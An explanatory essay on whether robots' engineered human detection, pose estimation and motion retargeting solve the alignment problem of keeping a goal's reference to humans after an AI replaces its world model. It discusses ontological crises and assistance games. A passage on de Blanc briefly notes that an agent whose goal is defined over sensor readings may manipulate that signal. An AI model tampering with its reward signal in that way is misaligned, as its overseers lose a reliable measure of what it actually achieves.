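# Whether robots' engineered human detection solves the problem of identifying humans in a changing world model

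## Recognising a person and referring to people

Industrial robots that share a workspace with people need to detect them so they can slow down or stop before hitting someone. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a typical case. A robot arm moves boxes from a conveyor to outbound boxes on a table, while an operator inspects, packs and refills beside it. A depth camera feeds software that tracks the operator's skeleton and reduces it to one point, the centre of the body. When that point is more than 1.6 metres away, the arm runs at full speed. It slows to three quarters, then half, then a quarter of that speed as the operator comes closer, and within 0.6 metres it stops.

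The skeleton tracker is a human-identification prior, meaning anything engineers build into a system about what a human looks like or where one will appear. Some of these priors are much more specific to humans than others. The meat-processing robot in *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) uses a model that locates 21 landmarks on a hand, and it halts as soon as one of them enters a warning zone in the camera image. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran a soldering robot without fencing on an electric-motor production line for five hours and ten minutes. Their safety monitor uses a laser scanner to estimate how much of each zone obstacles occupy. Anything that fills more than 0.1% of the inner zone stops the arm. The monitor has no category for people, so it would presumably stop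 for a trolley too.

Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, installed cameras that pick out people at two industrial partners, but a separate laser scanner stops the robot. The cameras only gather statistics on where operators stand, and the companies would not allow them into a working cell unless they were kept separate from the safety system. A robot can therefore behave safely around people even when its safety system has no representation of a person.

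Recognising a person means detecting whether one is present in an image, and engineers can measure how well a detector does this by checking its output against labelled examples. Researchers in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, ask a similar-sounding question about what the word "human" in a system's goal refers to. An AI system that plans ahead has a world model, which represents its surroundings and predicts what will happen, and a goal such as "keep humans safe" has to connect with something in that model. If the system later replaces its world model with a better one, "human" in the goal may no longer refer to people. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the general difficulty as one of saying what the relevant pieces of a world model are "pointing to" in the real world. The packing robot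 doesn't have this difficulty, because its speed rule takes a position from the tracker, and neither the rule nor the tracker changes while the robot works.

### Inferring what a person wants

One prominent line of alignment research starts instead from the problem of finding out what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an agent wants from what it does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) treats it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers.

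Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, set out the standard Bayesian version. An observer watches a demonstrator, the person whose behaviour it is to learn from, and records a trajectory ζ. This is a list of pairs, each holding a state and the action that the demonstrator took in it. For any candidate reward function r, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

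P(r | ζ) = P(ζ | r) P(r) / P(ζ)

The prior P(r) is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. To get P(ζ | r), the observer works out how someone who wanted r would behave, allowing for some noise, and multiplies the probabilities of the listed actions. The observer gives more weight to candidates that make the observed actions likely. An observer that has watched someone avoid spinach at home can then predict what that person will order in a restaurant.

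Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two flaws in applying inverse reinforcement learning directly. A robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function ends up trying to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people just do the task, whereas someone who wants a robot's help will often slow down to teach it. They proposed the assistance game, a formal model in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but must infer them from the human's behaviour. The two players, a human H and a robot R, each have their own set of actions and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only H sees at the start. At every step, both players observe the state of the world, choose their actions, collect the reward and see what the other chose. R then revises its belief about θ.

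An example from the same paper shows how the inference works. H makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so H slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, H would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If R starts with every value of θ equally likely and assumes that H is acting alone, it will then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to H. If H instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, R will estimate θ at 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50 to H, so H gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 afterwards.

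R learns all this from two items of stationery, without having to work out that H made them or which of the things in its surroundings is H. In the formal definition, R's policy is a function of the history of states, R's own actions and H's actions. This means someone has identified the human before the game begins, and R receives data already labelled as the human's actions.

Later work keeps this assumption in much larger games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in an environment based on the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. Paired with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the target structure and cut the human's building actions from about 200 to 158. The assistant has to infer which house the human wants, but not where the human is, because the game's state includes each player's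 location and the history records the human's action separately at every step. Two papers from July 2026 make the same assumption. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant's policy maps an observed human action to an action of its own, and in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot observes the human's action before it acts.

This simplification is sensible for studying preferences, but it means that success in an assistance game is no evidence that the assistant could have found the human unaided. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on what can go wrong in inverse reinforcement learning, explain where the simplification stops being reasonable. When an expert parks a car, a computer can log the signals to the steering wheel and brake, so the states and actions are already separate. A video of two co-pilots flying a plane contains only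 frames, so an algorithm has to infer that one pilot nudged the controls or nodded to the other. An off-the-shelf action classifier would make these inferences, but it would also build in answers to contested questions, such as whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex reveals anything about his values.

Even a dedicated channel can carry input from something other than the operator. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, Wentworth imagines an AI that infers its operator's wishes from keyboard input. A cat walks across the keys, and the AI mistakes the result for the operator's input. A patch then filters out the cat's input, along with some confusing but important input from the operator. Wentworth concludes that no channel in the world carries all of a human's output and nothing else.

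Rane and colleagues relaxed another assumption of inverse reinforcement learning, that the observer and demonstrator share the same concepts. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery but buys her coffee at a fast-food place because she does not realise that she could reach the bakery through an unlocked building. In simulated mazes modelled on her situation, an algorithm that modelled only rewards inferred, confidently but wrongly, that the demonstrator preferred the goal she visited more often. An algorithm that also modelled her concepts inferred her preference correctly. Both algorithms, though, started with a path already identified as the demonstrator's.

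### When the world model changes

In this field, an ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that a world model uses to describe the world. De Blanc argued in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that a change of ontology can leave an agent without a usable goal. His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the programmers can define the goal in terms of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, it can no longer tell how desirable any state is. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal is stated in terms that its new world model doesn't contain, and it has to resolve the crisis before it can plan.

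One way to avoid this problem is to define the agent's goal over its sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and an agent whose goal depends only on a signal may try to manipulate that signal.

De Blanc looked for a translation between the old ontology, O₀, and the new one, O₁. The utility function U gives a value to every state in O₀. If a function φ maps each state of O₁ to a probability distribution over the states of O₀, the agent can evaluate a new state by translating it back and applying U, which yields a new utility function, U ∘ φ. To choose φ, de Blanc required that each model be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts there what an action will do, and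 translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the sensors will show. A search program adjusts φ and a second map in the other direction until the total mismatch is the smallest it can find. The mismatch is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution departs from another.

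De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one, then discovers there are five. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best result from ten runs matched the old end cells with the new ones and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the goal still referred to the right end. Most people would give the same answer, but the right end is easy to find again because no other cell produces the same sensor reading. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies, and a world model that includes people is a very large ontology.

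The wider task, ontology identification, is to make a goal refer to the same things in the world however the AI comes to represent them. The standard example is the diamond maximiser, an imaginary AI with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Diamond is much simpler to define than human values, and its definition looks exact. It consists of carbon atoms that are each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. The AI's world model lists atoms as basic objects, with carbon as type 6, and records which atoms are bonded to each other. The goal is then simply to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

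Now the AI gathers evidence that only nuclear physics explains well. A person in its place would conclude that carbon atoms had always consisted of a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would keep counting them. This is called rebinding: attaching the terms of an old goal to the representations of a new world model. The AI's program has no step that does this. If the new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6, the count comes to zero under every plan, and the AI has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

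Restricting the AI to atomic models of physics does not help. The simplest atomic explanation of its experiments may then be that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear and quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in that imagined universe and neglect the real one.

Rebinding also requires choices that the old goal didn't require. For example, carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so a goal about carbon might or might not include it. A goal about persons would raise the same kind of question about chimpanzees once the world model described minds by their parts.

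Physics may be a poor guide to the case of humans, however. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs, and that this is why people can keep their values through upheavals in physics. Someone who learns quantum mechanics still knows who their neighbours are. Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that they would like to be able to say what happens to values if the high-level models themselves shift radically.

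An AI could make such a shift just by finding a more efficient representation, which is likely to happen long before it discovers new physics. A realistic AI would think in terms of wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, rather than model the whole world atom by atom, and it would keep looking for descriptions that need less computation. An AI that once represented each worker in a factory as a separate object might find that it can predict the factory with less computation from patterns of movement and workload, with no entry that corresponds to a worker. A goal that mentioned workers would then no longer refer to anything in the AI's model, just as happened with the diamond count.

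There are three views of what the robots' success means for this problem. The first is that engineers have already solved it, since robots find people with detectors trained on labelled human bodies and copy their movements with mappings that engineers wrote. The second is that engineers have only deferred it, because their methods work while the world model stays fixed, and an AI that replaces its world model could lose track of humans, including its own programmers. The third is that learning will supply the concept of a human, because a system that learns to predict the world well will need that concept anyway, and its goals can then refer to it.

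## How a robot finds its demonstrator and maps the body

A robot usually learns a movement from a video of a person in four steps. Software detects the person, locates the joints, fits a three-dimensional model of a human body to them, and converts the model's movements into robot movements. *From Video to Vision* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learns to carry objects this way, using one program to recover a person's motion from video and another to map that motion to the robot. Every step depends on something that people decided or labelled beforehand.

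### Detecting a person and locating the joints

A person detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a box around each person. Engineers train it on images in which annotators have drawn such boxes and labeled each with a class. If the detector also detects objects, it picks each box's class from a list that the engineers fixed before training.

Published accuracy figures for the later steps usually come from tests in which the box is already supplied. *InstantHMR* (2026), which presents a body-recovery system for phones, scores every method using the boxes that come with the benchmarks. One benchmark, 3DPW, has no boxes, so the testers draw one around the annotated joints and enlarge it by 20%. The video system in *DreamHMR* (Xu, Gong and Liu, 2026) also receives its boxes from a separate tracker, which has already picked out the target person. A system can therefore score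 well on these tests without having to find the person itself.

The next step is pose estimation, computing the positions of a person's joints from images. Engineers first choose a skeleton, a list of joints and the links between them. Annotators then mark the joints in thousands or millions of pictures. *SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for one of the most accurate current systems. An earlier version of the model estimated the joint positions, and trained annotators corrected them and recorded which joints were visible. The team found difficult pictures by using a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to search tens of millions of images for features such as acrobatics, poor lighting and people half hidden behind objects. They briefly described the current model's failures and used those descriptions to direct the next search.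 The training set, which also included footage from multi-camera studios and computer-generated people, came to seven million images.

### Fitting a body to the joints

An image gives two coordinates for each joint, but a robot needs three. To get the third, engineers use a parametric body model, a function that turns a short list of numbers into a human body. The most widely used one is SMPL. It takes shape parameters β, which describe a person's build, and pose parameters θ, which describe how each joint is rotated, and returns the positions of points on the skin. Multiplying these positions by a fixed matrix gives the joint positions. SMPL-X, a later version with hands and a face, has 10,475 surface points. It was learned from scans of people of different sizes, nationalities and genders, according to *Monocular Expressive Body Regression through Body-Driven Attention* (2020).

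*Keep it SMPL* (2016) presented an automatic way to fit such a model to a single photograph. A network estimates the two-dimensional joints, and an optimiser adjusts the body until its joints, projected into the image, land as close to them as possible. In simplified form, it looks for the β and θ that minimise

E(β, θ) = Σₖ ‖Π(jₖ(β, θ)) − xₖ‖² + λ E_prior(θ)

Here xₖ is the position of joint k in the image, jₖ is the same joint on the model body, and Π projects a point in space onto the image. Computing Π requires the camera's calibration, including its focal length. Someone has to measure the calibration, or another program has to estimate it, as in SAM 3D Body.

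The last term is needed because different poses can look the same in a photograph. Suppose a forearm is 25 cm long and, ignoring perspective, appears 15 cm long in the image. By Pythagoras, the wrist is either 20 cm nearer to the camera than the elbow or 20 cm further away, and both poses fit the image perfectly. The prior term penalises poses that people rarely adopt, so the optimiser will reject an elbow that bends backwards. *Expressive Body Capture* (2019) describes learning SMPL-X's prior from a large collection of motion-capture recordings and calls the prior critical for this reason.

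*PCHMR* (2026) distinguishes this kind of fitting from regression, in which a network predicts the body directly from the pixels. SAM 3D Body uses regression, but its training labels come from fitting. Meta's engineers used a learned prior over poses to fit bodies to the annotated images, then trained the network to reproduce the results. The finished network doesn't run the optimiser, but the prior helped shape the bodies it learned from.

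For each box, SAM 3D Body outputs a body's pose, shape and skeleton and the camera's position, but not whether the box contains a person. Given a box around a coat stand, the network would presumably return a thin human body in an odd pose. Xu and colleagues' model does have an output for whether the target person is present, but it still relies on the tracker to choose the target.

These systems have improved quickly. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the average distance between estimated and true joints on 3DPW fell from 81 mm for a leading 2023 system to about 55 mm for SAM 3D Body. On EMDB, another benchmark of people filmed outside the laboratory, the error fell from 119 mm to about 62 mm. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues reduced these errors to 51.9 mm and 58.3 mm by starting from a network trained to generate video. Their error was 107 mm on sequences in which part of the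 body was hidden.

How accurately a robot recovers a body also depends on where people mount its camera and which images they use to train its system. Yang and colleagues scored their system by the share of joints it placed within a set distance of the right spot, averaged over several distances. It scored 91% on ordinary photographs of people with varied builds, 73% on overhead views and 62% when the picture cut off the lower body. An older system, PromptHMR, scored 44% on the overhead views. On a dataset of people in close contact during sports, the error was 54 mm when the engineers left that dataset out of training and 34 mm when they included it.

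Until recently, the best of these systems were too slow to control a robot, since SAM 3D Body takes several seconds per image. *Fast SAM 3D Body* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cut this to about 65 milliseconds and used the faster system to steer a humanoid robot from a single ordinary camera.

### Mapping the body to the robot

A humanoid robot has different proportions from a person, a different distribution of weight and fewer ways to move at many joints. Body mapping, or retargeting, converts human movements into ones the robot can perform. A common method is General Motion Retargeting (GMR), which Araújo, Ze and colleagues developed at Stanford and described in *Retargeting Matters* (2025).

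GMR starts with a table that the user writes. Each row pairs a part of the human skeleton with a part of the robot, usually covering the torso, head, arms, hands, legs and feet. The program next rotates the human parts so that they line up with the robot's when both stand in a rest pose. It then scales the movement to the robot's size. For a body part b, the target position is

p_b^target = (h / h_ref) [ s_b (p_b − p_root) + s_root p_root ]

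where p_b is where the person's body part is, p_root is the root of the skeleton, normally the pelvis, and h is the person's height. The user sets the reference height h_ref and a separate scale factor s for each part, so the legs can shrink more than the arms.

Finally, the program searches for the robot's configuration q, which consists of the position and orientation of its root and the angle of every joint. It minimises

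Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ [ w^R_ij ‖R_i ⊖ R_j(q)‖² + w^p_ij ‖p_i^target − p_j(q)‖² ]  subject to  q⁻ ≤ q ≤ q⁺

The sum runs over the pairs in the table. For each pair, the first term measures how far the robot part's orientation, R_j(q), is from the human part's, R_i. The second measures the robot part's distance from its target position. The weights w, which the user can also set, determine how much each error counts. The limits q⁻ and q⁺ are the smallest and largest angles the robot's joints allow. To avoid poor solutions, GMR first solves a version that counts only orientations and the positions of the hands and feet, then uses the answer as the starting point for the full problem. It repeats this for every frame, starting from the previous frame's solution.

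A single arm shows how the minimisation works. Suppose a person holds the upper arm level in front of the body, with the forearm pointing straight up. The upper arm is 30 cm long and the forearm 25 cm, so with the shoulder at (0, 0), the elbow is at (30, 0) and the wrist at (30, 25). The robot's upper arm is 20 cm long and its forearm 15 cm. Its wrist cannot reach (30, 25), which is 39 cm from the shoulder, because its whole arm is only 35 cm long. *BeyondRetarget* (Xiong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scaling rule in which each segment keeps its direction but takes the length of the robot's segment. This puts the elbow's target at (20, 0) and the wrist's at (20, 15). The robot reaches both by bending its elbow 90 degrees.

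Now suppose the robot's elbow bends no further than 60 degrees. If the upper arm stays level, the elbow is exactly on target, but the wrist ends up at (27.5, 13), 7.8 cm from where it should be. Counting only positions and weighting both joints equally, the total squared error is about 60. The lowest error the program can reach is about 40, by raising the upper arm 7.6 degrees, which leaves the elbow 2.6 cm off and the wrist 5.7 cm off. If the user weights the wrist ten times as heavily as the elbow, the best solution raises the upper arm 11 degrees instead, so the robot's imitation of the same gesture depends partly on the weights the user chooses.

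The choice of points to match can matter even more. In *DexMV*, an earlier system for teaching a robot hand from video, Qin, Wu and colleagues found that matching only the fingertips lost the bend of the fingers, which then passed through the object they were meant to hold. They fixed this by also matching points halfway along the fingers. People also had to provide the recording setup, which consisted of two calibrated depth cameras on a frame around the workspace, an existing hand detector, a parametric hand model, and an object detector trained on a standard set of household items.

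To test how well mapped movements work as training material, Araújo and colleagues mapped 21 recorded human movements to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and trained a controller for each in simulation. For 14 of the movements, controllers succeeded at least 98% of the time with every mapping method. Results for the other seven depended on the method. An older method called PHC put parts of the robot below the floor in two long dances, by 60 cm in one case, and the controllers almost never completed either. GMR did much better overall, but in one dance the robot's waist angle jumped, and the controller finished only 51% of its runs in the more realistic simulator. Araújo and colleagues used the same weights for every movement and thought that some movements might need their own. *Human2Humanoid* (2026) likewise reports that GMR needs tuning for individual clips to avoid jitter, and that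 PHC can snap from one solution to another near the robot's joint limits.

*RoboMoCap* (Deshmukh, Tung and colleagues, 2026) compared mapping methods on a much larger set, 543 sessions lasting about 18 hours. A newer method, OmniRetarget, kept the matched body parts closest to their targets, with an average error of 35 mm, against 91 mm for GMR and 174 mm for PHC. It never put the robot through the floor, whereas GMR did so in 72.5% of frames. But on the paper's measure of success for whole clips, PHC scored 79.6%, OmniRetarget 53.6% and GMR 7.4%, so there is no settled best method. In both comparisons, the human movements came from performers in marker suits, so even a perfect result would only show that a robot can reproduce a body's movements once someone has located the body.

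Before mapping anything, PHC looks for the SMPL shape parameters that best fit the robot's own skeleton, in effect describing the robot as a human of unusual build. This is convenient mathematically, but it means the body model doesn't distinguish people from machines of roughly the same shape. That distinction depends entirely on the detector and on the engineer who decided which skeleton is the source and which is the target.

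Engineers also select the movements. *Gated Residual Body-Hand Coordination for Whole-Body Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) cites several recent systems that keep only the human movements a robot can follow. It also cites one finding that a curated subset can work better than a larger unfiltered collection.

Xiong and colleagues removed the body model as an intermediate step, because errors in recovering the human body carry over into the mapping. Their network converts video directly into robot movements. On the G1 its average error was 26 mm, compared with 39 mm for the best two-step system, which combines a body-recovery program with a mapping program. It also avoided some of the two-step systems' mistakes, such as putting the robot's hands in front when the person's hands were behind their back. But training still uses a human body model. The researchers chose 18 points that people and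 humanoid robots have in common, from the pelvis to the feet, and took their correct positions from SMPL bodies fitted to motion-capture data. To add a new robot, someone must specify its skeleton, its version of the 18 points and its proportions, then retrain part of the network for about an hour.

### The fixed camera ontology

The pipeline's ontology contains boxes of class "person", named joints, the pose and shape parameters of a body model, a list of object classes, and positions relative to a calibrated camera. The table of matching parts connects some of these to the robot. Engineers chose all of this before the robot began to work, and nothing the robot observes can add a category or redefine one. A fixed camera ontology here means a set of categories and measurements, defined on camera images, that people choose in advance and the system cannot revise.

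In a fixed ontology, the categories stay the same, but the camera can move as long as the software knows or can estimate where it is. The model can also keep learning. When Meta's engineers retrain SAM 3D Body on more difficult images, its estimate of the left elbow improves, but the output still means "left elbow", and the mapping program still sends it to the robot's left elbow.

Sometimes engineers do replace part of the ontology. SMPL mixes bone lengths with the soft tissue around the bones, so its shape parameters do not always correspond to bone lengths. *MHR* (Ferguson, Osman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a body model that controls the skeleton and the surface separately, and SAM 3D Body uses it. Existing software for humanoid robots is built for SMPL, so Fast SAM 3D Body includes a neural network that converts the new model's output into SMPL, more than 10,000 times faster than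 the earlier conversion by repeated fitting. This is rebinding on a small scale, since it attaches the old software's terms to a new representation. It works because both models describe the surface of a human body and because engineers knew in advance which two models to connect.

### Learning without a table of matching parts

Writing a table of matching parts is one answer to the correspondence problem, the question of which of the imitator's states and actions correspond to the demonstrator's. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001) discussed it as the problem of what to imitate and how. It arises whenever a learner watches someone else perform a task instead of receiving a recording made from its own point of view. In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) tried to let the learner find the correspondence on its own from raw images.

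They built on a method in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward for fooling it. This fails when the two act in different surroundings. If the expert's arm is red and the learner's is blue, the classifier can tell them apart by colour alone, and the learner cannot fool it by behaving better. The remedy is to remove from the classifier's input anything that reveals whose surroundings an image shows.

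The system has three networks for this. A feature extractor D_F turns each image oᵢ into a list of numbers σᵢ = D_F(oᵢ). A behaviour classifier D_R uses these features to predict cᵢ, whether the behaviour is an expert's. A domain classifier D_D uses them to predict dᵢ, whether the image comes from the demonstrator's environment or the learner's. With π as the learner's policy, the full objective is

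max over π, min over D_F, D_R and D_D of  Σᵢ [ CE(D_R(σᵢ, σᵢ₊ₙ), cᵢ) + λ CE(D_D(G(σᵢ)), dᵢ) ]

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when a classifier gives the right answer a low probability. The behaviour classifier takes images from two moments, n steps apart, because a single image often doesn't show whether someone is performing well. In the experiments, n was four.

The function G passes the features on unchanged when the networks compute their predictions, but reverses the sign of the corrections sent back through it during training. The domain classifier therefore learns to recognise the environment as well as it can, while the feature extractor learns to make this as hard as possible. If training succeeds, no classifier can distinguish the demonstrator from the imitator using the features. The constant λ sets how strongly training favours removing the environment from the features.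 If λ is too small, traces of the environment remain, and if it is too large, the features lose the information needed to judge the behaviour.

Training then alternates between two stages. In the first, the researchers update the three networks on recordings from both environments. These include recordings of a non-expert in the demonstrator's environment, so that the behaviour classifier has both good and bad performances to compare there. In the second, the learner practises, and its reward at each step is the probability D_R assigns to its behaviour being an expert's.

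*Third-Person Imitation Learning* used only simulated demonstrators and learners, with no humans in its experiments. In one task a point moved towards a target on a plane, and in another a two-jointed arm reached for one. In both, the demonstrator's version had a different target colour and a camera angle about 40 degrees away from the learner's, and the two arms also differed in length. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, only the pendulum's colour differed. The learner acquired reasonable behaviour in all three tasks and came fairly close to a learner that had demonstrations from its own viewpoint. But the method failed when the researchers changed the camera angle for the pendulum. The paper explains that, with no target in the scene, the remaining features contained too little information.

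These results show that a learner can handle modest differences in appearance without a hand-written mapping. They are weak evidence about recognising people, partly because the demonstrators were so simple. Each recording also came with a label for its environment, so the algorithm did not have to work out which images showed the demonstrator. It used these labels to remove from its features whatever set the demonstrator apart. That suits copying a task, but a goal that refers to humans needs features that preserve the difference.

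Xiong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning by Watching*, used videos of a real human hand, though the robots that learned from them were simulated. They first trained a network to translate images of the human into images of the robot. The network splits each image into content, such as where the arm and the object are, and style, such as whether the arm is made of skin or metal. Combining the content of a human image with a robot style produces an image of a robot in the same position. Training requires one collection of human images and one of robot images, which don't need to be matched in pairs.

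A second network finds keypoints in the translated pictures without labels. It learns to turn one video frame into another by moving small patches of features, which works best when the patches lie on things that move, such as the arm and the object. The robot then practises and gets a reward for resembling the translated video. If z_t is the list of keypoint positions at time t and z^E_p is the list from frame p of the video, the main part of the reward is −min_p ‖z_t − z^E_p‖, the negative distance to the most similar frame. A second part compares the movement from one moment to the next in the same way.

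With one human video per task, the robot succeeded in all ten test runs at reaching and pushing, eight of ten at sliding a puck and closing a drawer, and seven of ten at placing a cup under a coffee machine. An earlier translation method with 15 human videos failed every time at sliding and succeeded four times out of ten with the cup. People supplied far less than in the body-model pipeline, with no skeleton, joint labels or table of matching parts. They still sorted the videos into human and robot, filmed extra footage of hands moving at random above the table, and restricted the robot to similar positions. Each task also began with the objects in the same places. The method needs the human and robot arms to hold similar poses, and Xiong and colleagues expected it to do worse with more natural poses. In this system, "human" is only the name of one of the two image collections.

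### When the demonstrator wears the camera

Another way to avoid having to find the demonstrator is to put the camera on the demonstrator's head. The demonstrator is then the person wearing the headset, so no detector has to identify them, and their viewpoint resembles that of a robot with cameras in its head. Developers of large robot models now use such egocentric recordings on a large scale. One recent collection, EgoVerse, contains 1,362 hours from 2,087 people.

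A body-worn camera captures little of the wearer's own body. Deshmukh and colleagues recorded more than 200 hours of 14 people walking, climbing over obstacles and carrying things. Each wore six cameras on the head and one on each wrist. Because the legs and feet were often out of view, participants also wore suits with 53 reflective markers, which infrared cameras around a seven-metre-square studio tracked 120 times a second. To relate the footage to the marker data, the researchers attached markers to the headset and calibrated each head camera's position relative to them.

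The recordings show why software can't simply infer the legs from the head. The direction of the head differed from the direction of travel by a median of 9.5 degrees when people walked forward and 92.4 degrees when they walked sideways or backwards. Existing programs that reconstruct the whole body from head-worn sensors had average joint errors between 81 and 131 mm on these recordings, and they misjudged the length and direction of a step by at least 15 cm on average. None of the programs had trained on this dataset, and doing so could reduce these errors.

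When the demonstrator wears the camera, the software does not have to work out which person to learn from, because the recording comes from whoever has the headset on. This holds even with other people around, as in the collection's tasks where two people lift an object and carry it together.

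## The case that practice has solved the problem

Robots on factory floors and cars on city streets already detect people and respond correctly, and companies risk their business on this working. Someone who holds this view would add that a robot that reliably stops for people has identified them in the only sense that matters for their safety.

Hardly anyone argues in print that practice has answered the problem alignment theory poses. The closest is a remark by Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. In the McKinsey interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, she said that a robot coming towards her down an aisle must first recognise that she is "a human, not a stone pillar", then make itself safe. "It's a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it," she added. She was talking about collisions, not about goals that survive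 a change of world model. Elsewhere the view is mostly implicit. Engineers treat human detection as a component they can specify, buy and test, and some researchers propose to hard-wire concern for people into future AI.

The four arguments for this view are that correct behaviour is enough, that independent sensors compensate for one another's errors, that engineers retest a system whenever they change it, and that more capable systems recognise people better.

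### Correct behaviour is enough

Human drivers brake for pedestrians without being able to define a human being, and nobody thinks they need a definition. Under the sufficiency argument, the same standard applies to machines. A system has to respond correctly to people in the places where it operates, but it doesn't need a theory of what a person is.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that before designing a safe robot, the team asked what it should be safe for, where, and for whom. They chose factories and warehouses because they could make assumptions about the people and spaces there, and then check those assumptions.

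Driverless cars provide the largest body of evidence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were involved in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, 93% fewer than the about 93 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They were also involved in 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 for human drivers, and 8 that injured a motorcyclist, compared with 43. Crashes that injured anyone were 82% rarer, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77.

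Chance doesn't explain the gap, even though seven crashes is a small number. If crashes happen independently, a count of seven is compatible with a long-run average of about 3 to 14 over that distance. Even 14 would be about 85% below the human figure.

Waymo had to estimate the human crash rate. It must report every injury crash its cars are in, whereas drivers never report about 32% of theirs to the police, so the company adjusted the police data upwards. It also allowed for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it left out freeways. An earlier Waymo analysis, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted for publication, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. The general finding also has outside support from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, by IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS used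 its own test of which crashes the police would have recorded and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

This is strong evidence for the sufficiency argument, but weaker evidence about identifying people. Waymo calculates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes. About 390 of those (46%) were collisions between vehicles at intersections, and fewer than 90 involved pedestrians. A car that kept its distance from every solid object and never got distracted would have fewer crashes of all kinds, even if it couldn't tell a pedestrian from a postbox. Waymo's software does classify the road users around it, but a crash count doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from that classification.

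The record also covers only one domain. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Agility Robotics acknowledges the same limit in its own field and expects to need far more advanced technology, and more evidence, before its robots can work among the public in shops or homes.

### Sensors that stop for anything

The clearest case for engineered detection being enough comes from some industrial safety sensors. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. If something enters a zone an engineer has marked out, the machine stops. The monitor on Kim and colleagues' soldering line works this way.

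Bayes' rule shows how little such a stop reveals about what caused it. Suppose 30% of the things that enter the zone are people and the rest are trolleys and pallets. The probability that a person caused a particular stop is

P(human | stop) = P(stop | human) P(human) / P(stop)

If the scanner stops the machine for everything, P(stop | human) and P(stop) are both 1. P(human | stop) is then 30%, the same as the estimate without the scanner.

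The scanner can stop for any object, human or not, because stopping for a trolley delays production by only a few seconds. A goal such as "do what humans ask" has no similarly safe error, since a system that counted everything as human would also try to take instructions from things that aren't. The scanners' success is no evidence that anyone has solved the identification problem, because they don't distinguish humans from other objects.

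Humanoid robots can't rely on this method alone, as Melonie Wise, then Agility's product chief, explained in a talk that Tech Briefs reported. Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, so they monitor distances and stop when a person gets too close. A humanoid has to keep its balance, and it has to touch things to do its work. If it stopped for every object within reach, it could never pick up a box. Wise listed human detection as a separate challenge.

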